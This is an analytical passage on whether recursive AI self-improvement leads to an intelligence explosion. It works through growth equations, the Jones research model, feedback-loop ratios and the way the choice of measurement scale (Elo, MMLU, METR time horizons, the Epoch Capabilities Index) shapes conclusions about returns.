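Chalmers gives two reasons to think that this is not a serious obstacle. First, a design can be changed in an enormous number of ways, and a designer is stuck only if no small change improves it. Second, designers can go straight to a promising design that is very different from the current one, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping". The jet engine, for example, did not come from small improvements to the propeller. He allows that some designs may be out of reach of both small steps and leaps, but he expects the two methods together to take us far beyond ordinary human abilities.

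Having more directions makes it more likely that one leads upward, but it can also make that one harder to find. To hill-leap, a designer has to understand a distant region fairly well to know that it is worth leaping to. The leaps may continue if more intelligent systems can see further across the landscape, but if the distance they can see grows more slowly than the distance to the next good region, leaps will become rarer and the line of systems may stall on a peak.

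The possibility of a leap also limits what we can learn from a record of shrinking gains. Whether an infinite sum is finite doesn't depend on its first million terms. Suppose a line of AI systems halves its gains for twenty generations, as in Chalmers's example, and then finds a new architecture that gives 1% per generation from then on. Its intelligence has no ceiling, and passes 100 times its starting level about 440 generations after the change. A line that gains 10% per generation for forty generations and then starts halving its gains looks far more promising at first, but it levels off at about 50 times its starting intelligence. Ord concludes that returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we make strong assumptions about the pattern they follow. He still counts such measurements as limited evidence, and suggests also looking at how the returns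 have been changing.

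## When does feedback over time produce an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown?

Counting generations tells us how far a line of designers can get, but not how soon. Most recent models of self-improving AI therefore drop generations and describe how fast AI is improving at each moment. Write A for the level that AI has reached on some measure of capability. The usual starting assumption is that the rate of improvement depends on a power of that level:

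rate of improvement = k × A^p

Here k sets the overall speed, and the growth exponent p measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. When A doubles, the rate of improvement doubles if p is 1, quadruples if p is 2, and rises by 41% if p is 0.5.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1. If p is exactly 1, then A = e^t, which is exponential growth. For any other p, the solution is

A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p))

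With p = 0.5 this becomes (1 + t/2)², so A is 4 at time 2, 9 at time 4 and 16 at time 6. With p = 2 it becomes 1/(1 − t), so A is 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1. Every p above 1 produces such a finite-time singularity, at time 1/(p − 1).

| p | Kind of growth | Time to grow 100-fold | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 99 | 999,999 |
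| 0.5 | square of time | 18 | 1,998 |
| 0.9 | tenth power of time | 5.8 | 29.8 |
| 1 | exponential | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic, singularity at 10 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| 2 | hyperbolic, singularity at 1 | 0.99 | 0.999999 |

The percentage growth rate is the rate of improvement divided by A, or k × A^(p − 1). It stays constant when p is 1. This case corresponds to exact proportionality, because AI that is 10% better has a 10% higher rate of improvement. Under the formal thesis, G′/G never falls as intelligence rises. The equivalent condition here is that the percentage growth rate never falls, so p must be at least 1.

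The table also suggests that this threshold matters less than its reputation implies, at least for a hundredfold rise. That rise takes about 60% longer with an exponent of 0.9, where percentage growth slows down, than with an exponent of 1.1, where growth heads for infinity in a finite time. A millionfold rise takes four times as long with the lower exponent.

### Why the ceiling disappears

Intelligence has a ceiling under the rule G′ = c × G^q if q is below 1, but the growth equation sets no ceiling for any value of p, even though p below 1 looks like the same kind of diminishing return.

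Under the earlier rule, a designer's ability fixes the level of the best machine it can build, so a designer at the ceiling would gain nothing from another thousand years of work. In the growth equation, ability determines how much the designer adds to what already exists. If A starts at 1 and each system adds 0.1 × √A to the design it inherits, the first four generations reach 1.1, 1.205, 1.315 and 1.429. The percentage gains shrink from the initial 10%, so the ratio version of the thesis is false here, but intelligence still reaches about 35 times its starting level after 100 generations and passes 100 times after about 180.

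Ordinary research looks more like the second picture, because AI developers inherit code, data and published results and don't have to reinvent neural networks before improving one. But the growth equation also implies that enough time can make up for any lack of ability, since A eventually passes every level even with p = 0, where better AI doesn't speed up research at all. That is hard to believe, because a colony of mice would never design a computer, however long it worked. Each picture may be right over a different range, with improvements accumulating until the designers can't understand the next one.

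### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a more general equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Thorstad explains optimization power as the design effort going into a system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance as the amount of that effort needed for a unit of improvement. The equation is close to a definition, so we can't use it to predict anything until we specify how both quantities change as the system gets more intelligent.

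Suppose the AI does all the work on itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, p is 0.5. If it is inversely proportional to intelligence, p is 2 and there is a singularity.

Bostrom's 18-month example relies on the last of these. Before AI contributes much to its own design, outside researchers make a constant effort, c, and intelligence doubles every 18 months. Constant effort produces exponential progress only if recalcitrance is falling as intelligence rises, so Bostrom sets it at 1/I, where I is intelligence. The AI then starts contributing effort equal to its own intelligence, which gives

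rate of change = (c + I) × I

Time is measured from the crossover, when the AI contributes as much as everyone else combined. This equation gives a first doubling after 7.5 months and a singularity after 18 months.

Almost all of this speed comes from the falling recalcitrance. If we hold recalcitrance constant from the crossover onwards and change nothing else, the first doubling takes 10.5 months, which is not much longer. But a thousandfold rise then takes over 13 years, only slightly less than the 15 years it would take if intelligence kept doubling every 18 months. Bostrom offered the example as an illustration, and its assumption that recalcitrance falls is weak. The 18-month doubling resembles Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but as Thorstad points out, the chip industry sustained that pace with enormous increases in labour and capital. If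 effort was growing that quickly, steady exponential progress is not evidence that recalcitrance was falling.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what returns an AI gets when it reinvests its cognitive gains in improving its own cognition. He introduces the question with a nuclear reactor, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that result from each one. If we apply the same arithmetic to AI, and each improvement leads to further improvements worth 0.9 times as much, an initial gain of 1 point grows to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points in all. At a factor of 0.5 the total is 2 points, and at 1 or above it grows without limit.

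The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count rose that slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerged late, and without them the factor would have been below 1. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately and the factor had been the same, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the multiplication factor determines whether the process sustains itself, but the speed of growth also depends on the delay in the loop.

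Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below 1. In an "intelligence combustion", it is slightly above 1, and AI grows at a steady exponential rate, as the world economy does. In an "intelligence explosion", it is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its own software instead of waiting for new chip factories.

He argues for a fizzle on the grounds that most search problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance. An AI that does an amount of work w on itself would then get a return of log(w), and reinvesting that would give log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later returns barely change. But this series has a ceiling because each round recalculates the whole return instead of adding to the last one, as also happens with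 G′ = c × G^q. If the AI kept its earlier gains and added log(A) to them in each period, it would grow without limit, slightly faster than linearly. Someone who expects a fizzle therefore has to defend both the logarithmic returns and the claim that gains don't accumulate.

Yudkowsky expects an explosion, and his reasoning starts with the progress that a steady outside effort produces. He then "folds in" the feedback by letting the system's own ability set the amount of effort. We can work out what this does to the exponent:

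- If steady effort produces linear progress, folding in the feedback makes growth exponential.
- If steady effort produces exponential progress, folding in the feedback gives p = 2 and a singularity.
- If progress follows the square root of total effort, so that every doubling takes four times as much effort in total, folding in the feedback produces only linear growth.

On this reasoning, the outcome depends on whether a fixed team of designers could keep making at least linear progress. He believes that natural selection's progress was linear or slightly faster when it produced human intelligence.

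He also predicts that a self-improving system will either get stuck without outside help or break through into rapid growth, with perhaps only a narrow band in between. The power-law equation doesn't support this. If p is at least 1, growth never slows in percentage terms, however low the starting point. If p is slightly below 1, the system keeps improving at a respectable pace indefinitely. For there to be a threshold, returns must change as ability rises, for example if there is an early range of ability that weak systems can't get past.

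### The Jones model

Most current models of AI progress come from the economics of research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that separates the number of researchers, L, from the level of technology, A:

rate of improvement = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI by letting A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, so A rose 700-fold on that measure.

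The number λ (lambda) represents the crowding effect. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers working at the same time make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The number β (beta) represents the fishing-out effect, in which ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts a fixed team's percentage rate of progress by 24%.

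If the team never grows, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows in percentage terms. Technology has still grown exponentially, which Jones attributed to the growing number of researchers. If their number rises at a steady percentage rate, technology eventually rises at r times that rate, where r is the returns ratio, λ/β. For AI, according to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

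Now suppose that AI does the research. With a fixed amount of computing power, C, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

rate of improvement = k × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p exceeds 1, which is true exactly when λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the growth exponent instead.) In both of the following cases, λ = 0.5 and ideas get harder to find.

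| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio, r | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra labour needed to keep the pace steady after A doubles | 74% | 130% |
| Extra labour that the AI supplies when A doubles | 100% | 100% |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Time for 10 doublings, if the first takes a year | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Time for 20 doublings | 11.2 years | 41.8 years |

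With β = 0.4, each doubling of software makes research so much harder that we would need 74% more researchers to keep up the pace. But the same doubling supplies 100% more researchers, so progress speeds up. With β = 0.6, we would need 130% more, so progress slows down. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't rule out acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue on this basis that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

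Thorstad objects that even slightly diminishing research productivity would compound into a large drag over many cycles of self-improvement. This is correct, but in the Jones model the research labour compounds too. After 20 doublings with β = 0.4, the increased difficulty of finding ideas has cut the percentage growth rate by a factor of 256, but the extra labour has raised it by a factor of 1,024, so growth is four times as fast as at the start. The objection succeeds in this model only if the increased difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the benefit of the extra labour.

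The two cases above hold computing power constant. If it grows, the feedback multiplies the effect on software, even when r is below 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, each doubling of computing power eventually brings five doublings of software. Without the feedback, each doubling of human researchers brings only 0.83 doublings. When r is below 1, software growth with the feedback is exponential instead of accelerating and needs ever more chips to continue, but it could still be extremely fast.

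The derivation assumes that better software is equivalent to more researchers of the same quality, so it leaves out any effect of AI becoming smarter. Ord says it describes a "labour explosion". It also includes only one way for AI to speed up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a second, in which AI becomes able to do research tasks it previously couldn't do at all.

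Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule for combining feedback loops. The strength of each link in a loop is its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. We multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the results, and growth accelerates if the total is above 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the direct effect of existing software on further progress contributes 1 − β, or 0.6, and the loop through AI labour contributes 0.5, for a total of 1.1. If a 1% gain in software efficiency raised AI's research ability by only 0.5%, the AI labour loop would contribute 0.25 and the total would drop to 0.85.

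These elasticities can change. AI may run short of training data, computing power for experiments, or human help with the parts of research it can't do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn that acceleration at one time doesn't imply acceleration forever.

### When acceleration becomes a singularity

With a power law, all accelerating growth leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is peculiar to power laws. He lets the rate of improvement be any function f(A) of the current level A, instead of k × A^p. Improving by a small amount dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time to go from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If f is always positive, there is a singularity exactly when this integral is finite.

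For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is 1, which matches the singularity at time 1 in the first table. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, so exponential growth never reaches infinity. Ord's main example, f(A) = A × log A, lies between the two. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, but the integral is still infinite, so there is no singularity. If A starts at 2.7, it is about 15 at time 1, 1,600 at time 2 and 500 million at time 3. This rule could arise if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number.

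If we change log A to (log A)^1.01, the integral is finite and there is a singularity at time 100. When A reaches a million, the two rules give rates of improvement that differ by less than 3%, so we couldn't tell them apart with any realistic measurement of AI progress. Rising growth rates don't help much either, because growth can keep accelerating without a singularity. If monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

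This difference matters less for superintelligence than for mathematics, because superintelligence requires only a high but finite level of intelligence. A singularity requires more than the proportionality thesis, because exact proportionality fails the integral test. It is even harder to reach when improvements take time to feed back.

### Why returns so far cannot settle the outcome

The integral test depends on the whole range up to infinity, so the finite part that AI has already covered can't decide the answer. The same is true of the sum of the gains over generations. Suppose that we measure p = 0.5 from 1 to 1,000, and that p then changes to 1.5. The climb to 1,000 takes 61 units of time, and every measurement during it would suggest a slowdown, but getting from there to infinity takes only another 63.

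The opposite mistake is just as easy. Since k × A^p is positive at every level, a ceiling needs an extra damping term, one that is negligible at first but eventually cancels the growth. For example:

rate of improvement = A² − A³/1,000

When A is 10, the damping term reduces the rate by only 1%, and the measured exponent is 1.99. The exponent stays above 1 until A reaches 500. At 1,000 the two terms cancel, so A never passes that level. Without damping, A would become infinite at time 1, but with damping it reaches 500 at about time 1.005 and 990 at about 1.01.

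Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a singularity literally to happen. The claim is that hyperbolic growth describes part of the path well, and in this example it does so for most of a 500-fold rise. The damping comes too late to matter if superintelligence is at a level of 100, but if it is at 2,000, the early measurements were badly misleading.

Thorstad's real example is world population, which grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 predicted it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and he cites projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that a defender of the singularity must show that rapid growth will last while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. This demand is fair, and the integral test shows why no amount of past data can meet it. The same demand applies to sceptics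 who infer from today's shrinking returns that returns will keep shrinking.

### Gain against frontier hardness

Even if measurements can't settle where growth will end, they may show whether AI progress is amplifying itself at present. This is the aim of a model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. It compares two effects of a small rise in AI's research capability. The rise makes future research more productive, because better AI helps with it, and Burtsev calls the size of this effect the gain. It also makes research less productive, because the easier discoveries have gone, and the size of that effect is the hardness of the frontier. Their ratio is a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

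R = realised gain / frontier hardness

A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effects die away if R is below 1. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale the Jones model has a constant gain of λ and a constant hardness of β. R therefore equals the returns ratio, λ/β, which is 1.25 and 0.83 in the two cases with λ = 0.5.

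The new model lets both quantities change as AI advances. It also distinguishes potential gain from realised gain. AI may produce excellent research ideas, but some fail in evaluation, wait for human review or never make it into the next system. If the potential gain is twice the hardness but only 40% of that gain is realised, R is 0.8.

R doesn't depend on the baseline speed of research. More money, computing power or staff can speed up progress without changing whether it amplifies itself, so fast progress alone is poor evidence of self-amplification. Delay also limits the pace of progress. If R is 2 and an improvement takes half a year to lead to better research, its effects can double at most every half year, however much effort goes into each cycle.

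Burtsev then adds a frontier that current methods can't pass. Hardness rises towards infinity as AI approaches this frontier, so R eventually falls below 1 and any explosion ends. In the simulations, AI starts at 0 and the frontier is at 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, is at 0.5, and superintelligence is at 0.8. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach AGI, a figure chosen to match expert surveys. The scenarios differ only in the potential gain.

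| Potential gain | When R is above 1 | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | never | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | for a while, ending before AGI | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | until after AGI | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | until after superintelligence | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates mean little because nobody has measured the gain or the hardness, and Burtsev chose the values to illustrate different patterns. The third scenario shows that feedback too weak to sustain itself can still greatly shorten the timetable. R peaks at only about 1.06 and drops back below 1 well before AGI, yet the time from AGI to superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to 12. All five scenarios reach superintelligence only because the model places it below the frontier, and whether it lies there is a large part of the dispute over ceilings.

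A new architecture or training method could move the frontier outwards, which would lower the hardness and raise R at once. AI might therefore go through several bursts of self-amplifying progress, each ending as the methods behind it reach their limits.

R can also be above 1 for a group of labs even when it is below 1 for each lab alone. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. Their combined R is 1.1. Someone who studied either lab alone would find that its AI could not sustain its own improvement, even though the two labs together were accelerating.

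## On what scale of intelligence can gains be called proportionate?

All of the models above assign a number to AI and describe how it grows, so their results depend on the scale we use. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will "almost certainly" be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that match our intuitions well enough for its conclusion to mean that AI will be far more intelligent than people. Conversely, if the argument fails on one measure, we can often find another on which it works.

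### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. A ratio scale, such as length in centimetres, has a non-arbitrary zero, so ratios are meaningful as well. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* gives the standard warning against using an interval scale to conclude that one place is twice as hot as another. A rise from 10°C to 20°C looks like a 100% increase, but the same rise is 36% in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68) and only 3.5% in kelvins, which start at absolute zero.

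The phrase "10% more intelligent" therefore needs a ratio scale, but Chalmers's formal definition doesn't require one. He says a function measures a capacity if it gives higher numbers to systems that have more of it, which requires only an ordinal scale. He adds in brackets that one might also want the numbers to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense", and without this optional condition the word "proportionate" has no meaning.

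The thesis still holds under some kinds of rescaling. If we square every score, a 10% gain becomes a 21% gain, but this happens to intelligence and design capacity alike, so strict tracking still holds if it held before. Taking logarithms, however, turns ratios into differences, so the ratio version of the thesis on one scale is the points version on the logarithm of that scale. For example, the rule G′ = G + 10 satisfies only the points version, but if we score each system at 1.01^G instead of G, every designer can build a system that scores 10.5% more than itself, and the ratio version is true.

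Even the harmless rescalings change how far away superintelligence seems. When design capacity rises with the 0.95th power of intelligence, the ceiling in the earlier example is 6.7 times the starting level. If we cube all the scores, the ceiling is about 304 times the starting level. The same line of machines now achieves a hundredfold gain, which it fell far short of on the original scale.

Chalmers defines superintelligence as being as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is ambiguous in a similar way. If the mouse scores 1 and the human scores 100, superintelligence begins at 199 if we compare differences and at 10,000 if we compare ratios. Starting from the human's score, with gains of 10% per generation, it takes 8 generations to reach 199 and 49 to reach 10,000.

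### The same machines on three scales

Suppose a measure A starts at 2 and rises by 10% per generation. The table shows A, its base-2 logarithm, and A/(1 + A), with the percentage gain over the previous generation in brackets.

| Generation | A | log₂ A | A/(1 + A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2.2 (10%) | 1.138 (13.8%) | 0.688 (3.1%) |
| 10 | 5.19 (10%) | 2.38 (6.1%) | 0.838 (1.6%) |
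| 50 | 235 (10%) | 7.88 (1.8%) | 0.9958 (0.04%) |
| 100 | 27,561 (10%) | 14.75 (0.9%) | 0.99996 (0.0004%) |

On the first scale, the proportionality thesis is true and intelligence explodes. On the second, each generation adds the same 0.1375 points, so growth is linear and the percentage gains shrink towards zero. The third scale has a ceiling at 1, and by generation 50 each machine scores practically the same as its maker. All three columns describe the same machines, but someone who saw only the third would conclude that returns had collapsed.

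A hundredfold rise takes 49 generations on the first scale and 720 on the second. On the third, even a 50% rise is impossible.

### A scale on which every gain is 10%

Now suppose that AI has a real ceiling, a level of performance that successive machines approach and never pass. As long as design capacity rises smoothly with intelligence, and every designer below the ceiling can build something better than itself, there is still a scale on which every generation gains exactly 10%. We can construct it as follows:

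1. Give the first machine a score of 1, and give the best machine it can design a score of 1.1.
2. Take all the possible machines between those two and score them in order, from 1 to 1.1, in any way that leaves no gaps.
3. Give the best machine that each of these can design 1.1 times its designer's score. If a designer scores 1.05, for example, its best design scores 1.155.
4. Repeat the third step for the new machines, then for the ones they can design, and so on.

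The scores stay in the right order because a more intelligent designer always has a better best design. They also cover every level below the ceiling, since there is no earlier level at which progress stalls. In effect, a machine's score is 1.1 raised to the number of generations it takes to get there. Mathematicians call the underlying rule Abel's equation, after Niels Henrik Abel. It asks for a function α that goes up by exactly 1 whenever we apply the design rule f:

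α(f(x)) = α(x) + 1

Here α counts generations, including fractions of a generation for the machines in between.

The rule G′ = 1.1 × √G, which has a ceiling at 1.21, is a convenient example because we can write the new scale as a formula:

new score = (ln 1.21 / ln(1.21/G))^0.1375

| Generation | G | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.154 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.182 | 1.331 |
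| 4 | 1.196 | 1.464 |
| 49 | 1.210 | 106.7 |

On the new scale, both the takeoff condition and strict tracking hold, so Chalmers's proof applies and the scores pass every finite level. After 49 generations, the machines score more than a hundred times as high as the first one. On the old scale, they are within one part in a thousand trillion of the ceiling and have improved by only about 1% since generation 4. The 10% figure is also arbitrary. We could have made every gain 1%, or had the score double each time.

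If we are free to choose the scale, the thesis adds very little to Good's claim that better designers design better machines. It becomes substantial only if something other than the design process fixes the scale.

Rescaling cannot make the argument work if the takeoff condition fails, because a designer that can build only systems worse than itself on one scale can build only worse systems on every scale. Rescaling also cannot help if some machines are more intelligent than others but worse at design.

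### What survives a change of scale

Rescaling doesn't affect claims about order if it keeps the systems in the same order. One such claim is that a line of machines will eventually pass some particular system, such as the best human mathematician. Another is Chalmers's loose tracking, which requires only that enough G guarantees any given level of H, so it doesn't matter how we number the levels of G.

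*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines the same question for growth over time. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. If A grows as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than exponential, its logarithm grows as 0.05t², which is slower than exponential. So whether AI progress is "faster than exponential" depends on whether it is measured by A or log A. But Ord points out that A passes every finite level before some date, which is a finite-time singularity, exactly when log A does. The integral test for a singularity adds up the time spent at each level, and taking the logarithm relabels the levels without changing those times.

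This is less helpful than it sounds. If A = 1/(1 − t), both A and its natural logarithm become infinite at time 1. But at time 0.999999, when A has reached a million, its logarithm is only 13.8. Two observers using these scales would agree on when growth becomes infinite, but disagree about nearly everything before then.

Raising the intelligence scale to a positive power can change the growth exponent p, but never moves it from one side of 1 to the other. For example, squaring the scale changes an exponent of 2 to 1.5 and an exponent of 1.1 to 1.05. Taking logarithms, however, can turn accelerating growth into slowing growth.

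A singularity can appear on one measure and not on another. If A = 1/(1 − t), then A becomes infinite at time 1, but A/(1 + A) equals 1/(2 − t), which only reaches 1 at that time and is still rising at a finite rate. Physicists call an infinity a coordinate singularity if it comes from the way we measure a thing and not from the thing itself. Ord's example is Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which had an infinity at the event horizon that physicists took decades to recognise as an artefact. He thinks an infinity in a measure of AI progress could be an artefact too. For example, engineers often measure a system's reliability by the mean time between failures. If the system's error rate falls to zero, this measure becomes infinite, while the percentage of correct answers reaches 100.

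The rate of growth also depends on the clock used to measure it. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who contributed to the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, asked whether anyone could see an intelligence explosion, from the inside or the outside. If everything in a world speeds up together, its inhabitants' clocks speed up too, and they may notice nothing. Chalmers replies that some processes would probably keep their old speed and provide a comparison, and that new algorithms would make a visible difference in any case. Suppose that each generation takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then finish within twice the length of the first on an outside clock, but the process goes on forever on a clock that ticks once per generation. This change of clock therefore removes the singularity, whereas taking the logarithm of intelligence does not.

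Hutter also found it hard to distinguish greater speed from greater intelligence. Chalmers agrees, and suggests separating faster execution from better algorithms and then stipulating which counts as "intelligence".

### Chess ratings and Thorstad's argument from computing power

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. On almost every measure of performance, he says, exponential growth in computing power has brought linear gains at best, so exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially. His main evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022). *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* covers chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. It reports that a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go on the Elo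 scale, the usual rating system for players.

But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Ord explains that it is based on a model in which each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, adjusted to look like an older chess rating. On the usual version, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. So saying that chess programs improve only linearly in Elo is equivalent to saying that their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

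In Thorstad's calculation, ten times the computing power gains a chess program 242 Elo points, which multiplies its odds of winning, and so its strength, by about 4. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019, a 24% annual rise in strength. On this scale, exponential growth in computing power is enough for exponential growth in performance, contrary to Thorstad's conclusion.

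His claim that performance grows sublinearly holds in a weaker form. Strength is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.6, so doubling the computing power makes a program only about 52% stronger. But this also depends on the scale, because if we squared the strengths, the exponent would be about 1.2 and the same programs would show increasing returns.

The other three areas are measured on scales with limits. Tenfold computing power raises the accuracy of simulated proteins by 6.7 points out of 100, cuts the error of three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree, and increases the share of BP's wells that succeed by 43 percentage points. A forecast's error cannot fall below zero, and three successive gains of 43 points would put BP's success rate above 100%, so gains like these cannot be exponential for long.

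Thorstad anticipates the objection that his measures correlate imperfectly with intelligence, and invites defenders to supply others that rise exponentially. Playing strength is one such measure, but supplying it doesn't help them much, because the Abel construction can produce a measure that rises exponentially whenever machines keep getting better. Linear growth on another scale is almost guaranteed too.

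Thorstad's second argument is about hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which many people will find implausible. Thorstad says that anyone who accepts the figure must explain what they mean by intelligence, and why a system with a much higher score should be better at designing AI or have extraordinary powers.

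The example doesn't establish that intelligence grows sublinearly. If 33 million seems too high, we might prefer 35,000, the figure implied by the relation between computing power and chess strength, or 25, the number of times the transistor count doubled. We may be able to rule out 33 million by intuition, but we can't use intuition to decide which of the others is right.

Still, the example shows clearly why the thesis needs to specify a scale. On the transistor scale, hardware improves a hundredfold about every 13 years. If "a hundred times human intelligence" meant a gain of that kind, we would have no reason to call the result superintelligence. A scale on which rapid growth is easy tends to make a hundredfold gain less impressive.

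Thorstad also mentions scaling laws, which relate an AI model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to its size, data and computing power. He notes that on the leading estimates, improvement falls short of even the proportionality that Chalmers needs. But a language model's loss is based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word, so it raises the same problem as Elo. Scaling laws also relate resources to performance, whereas the thesis relates a designer's intelligence to that of the systems it designs.

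### Test scores, time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research shows diminishing returns. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

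MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks, regardless of how fast their intelligence was growing. Suppose the larger gain took a model from 50% to 66.1%, and the smaller one took a model from 92% to 95.6%. The first multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.95. The second multiplies them by 1.89 and cuts the number of mistakes almost in half. These starting scores are only illustrative, but they show that gains of 16.1 and 3.6 points can be nearly the same improvement in odds. Returns to AI research may well be diminishing, but scores close to the maximum are poor evidence either way.

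The time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has the opposite problem. It measures how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. It can rise without limit, and it has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. But Ord compares it to the mean time between failures, a measure of reliability. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the benchmark, however long they were. It could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples, continuing to learn on the job, or being creative. Other systems could also be much more capable, solving harder problems with less computing power. When Ord wrote, METR's tasks took people at most 16 hours, so the benchmark couldn't have measured very long horizons.

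The research organisation Epoch AI tries to get round the limits of single tests with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and fit them so that the model's predicted score depends on the gap between the two:

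score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If two models were tested on different benchmarks, we can still compare them through other models that were tested on both.

The predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every capability C and difficulty D, or if we multiply them all by a constant and divide every α by it. The data therefore fix neither the zero nor the unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The result is at best an interval scale. A model that would score below 50% on WinoGrande has a negative capability, and "10% more" than a negative number makes no sense as a claim about intelligence.

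The published index uses different anchors. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, the index scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150, which puts GPT-5 15% ahead. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1.81 and 1.97 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which puts it 46% ahead of the first version and 35% ahead of the second. Their formula for converting capability to a METR time horizon puts GPT-5 ahead by factors of about 22 and 12, although the difference in capability between the models is the same in each case.

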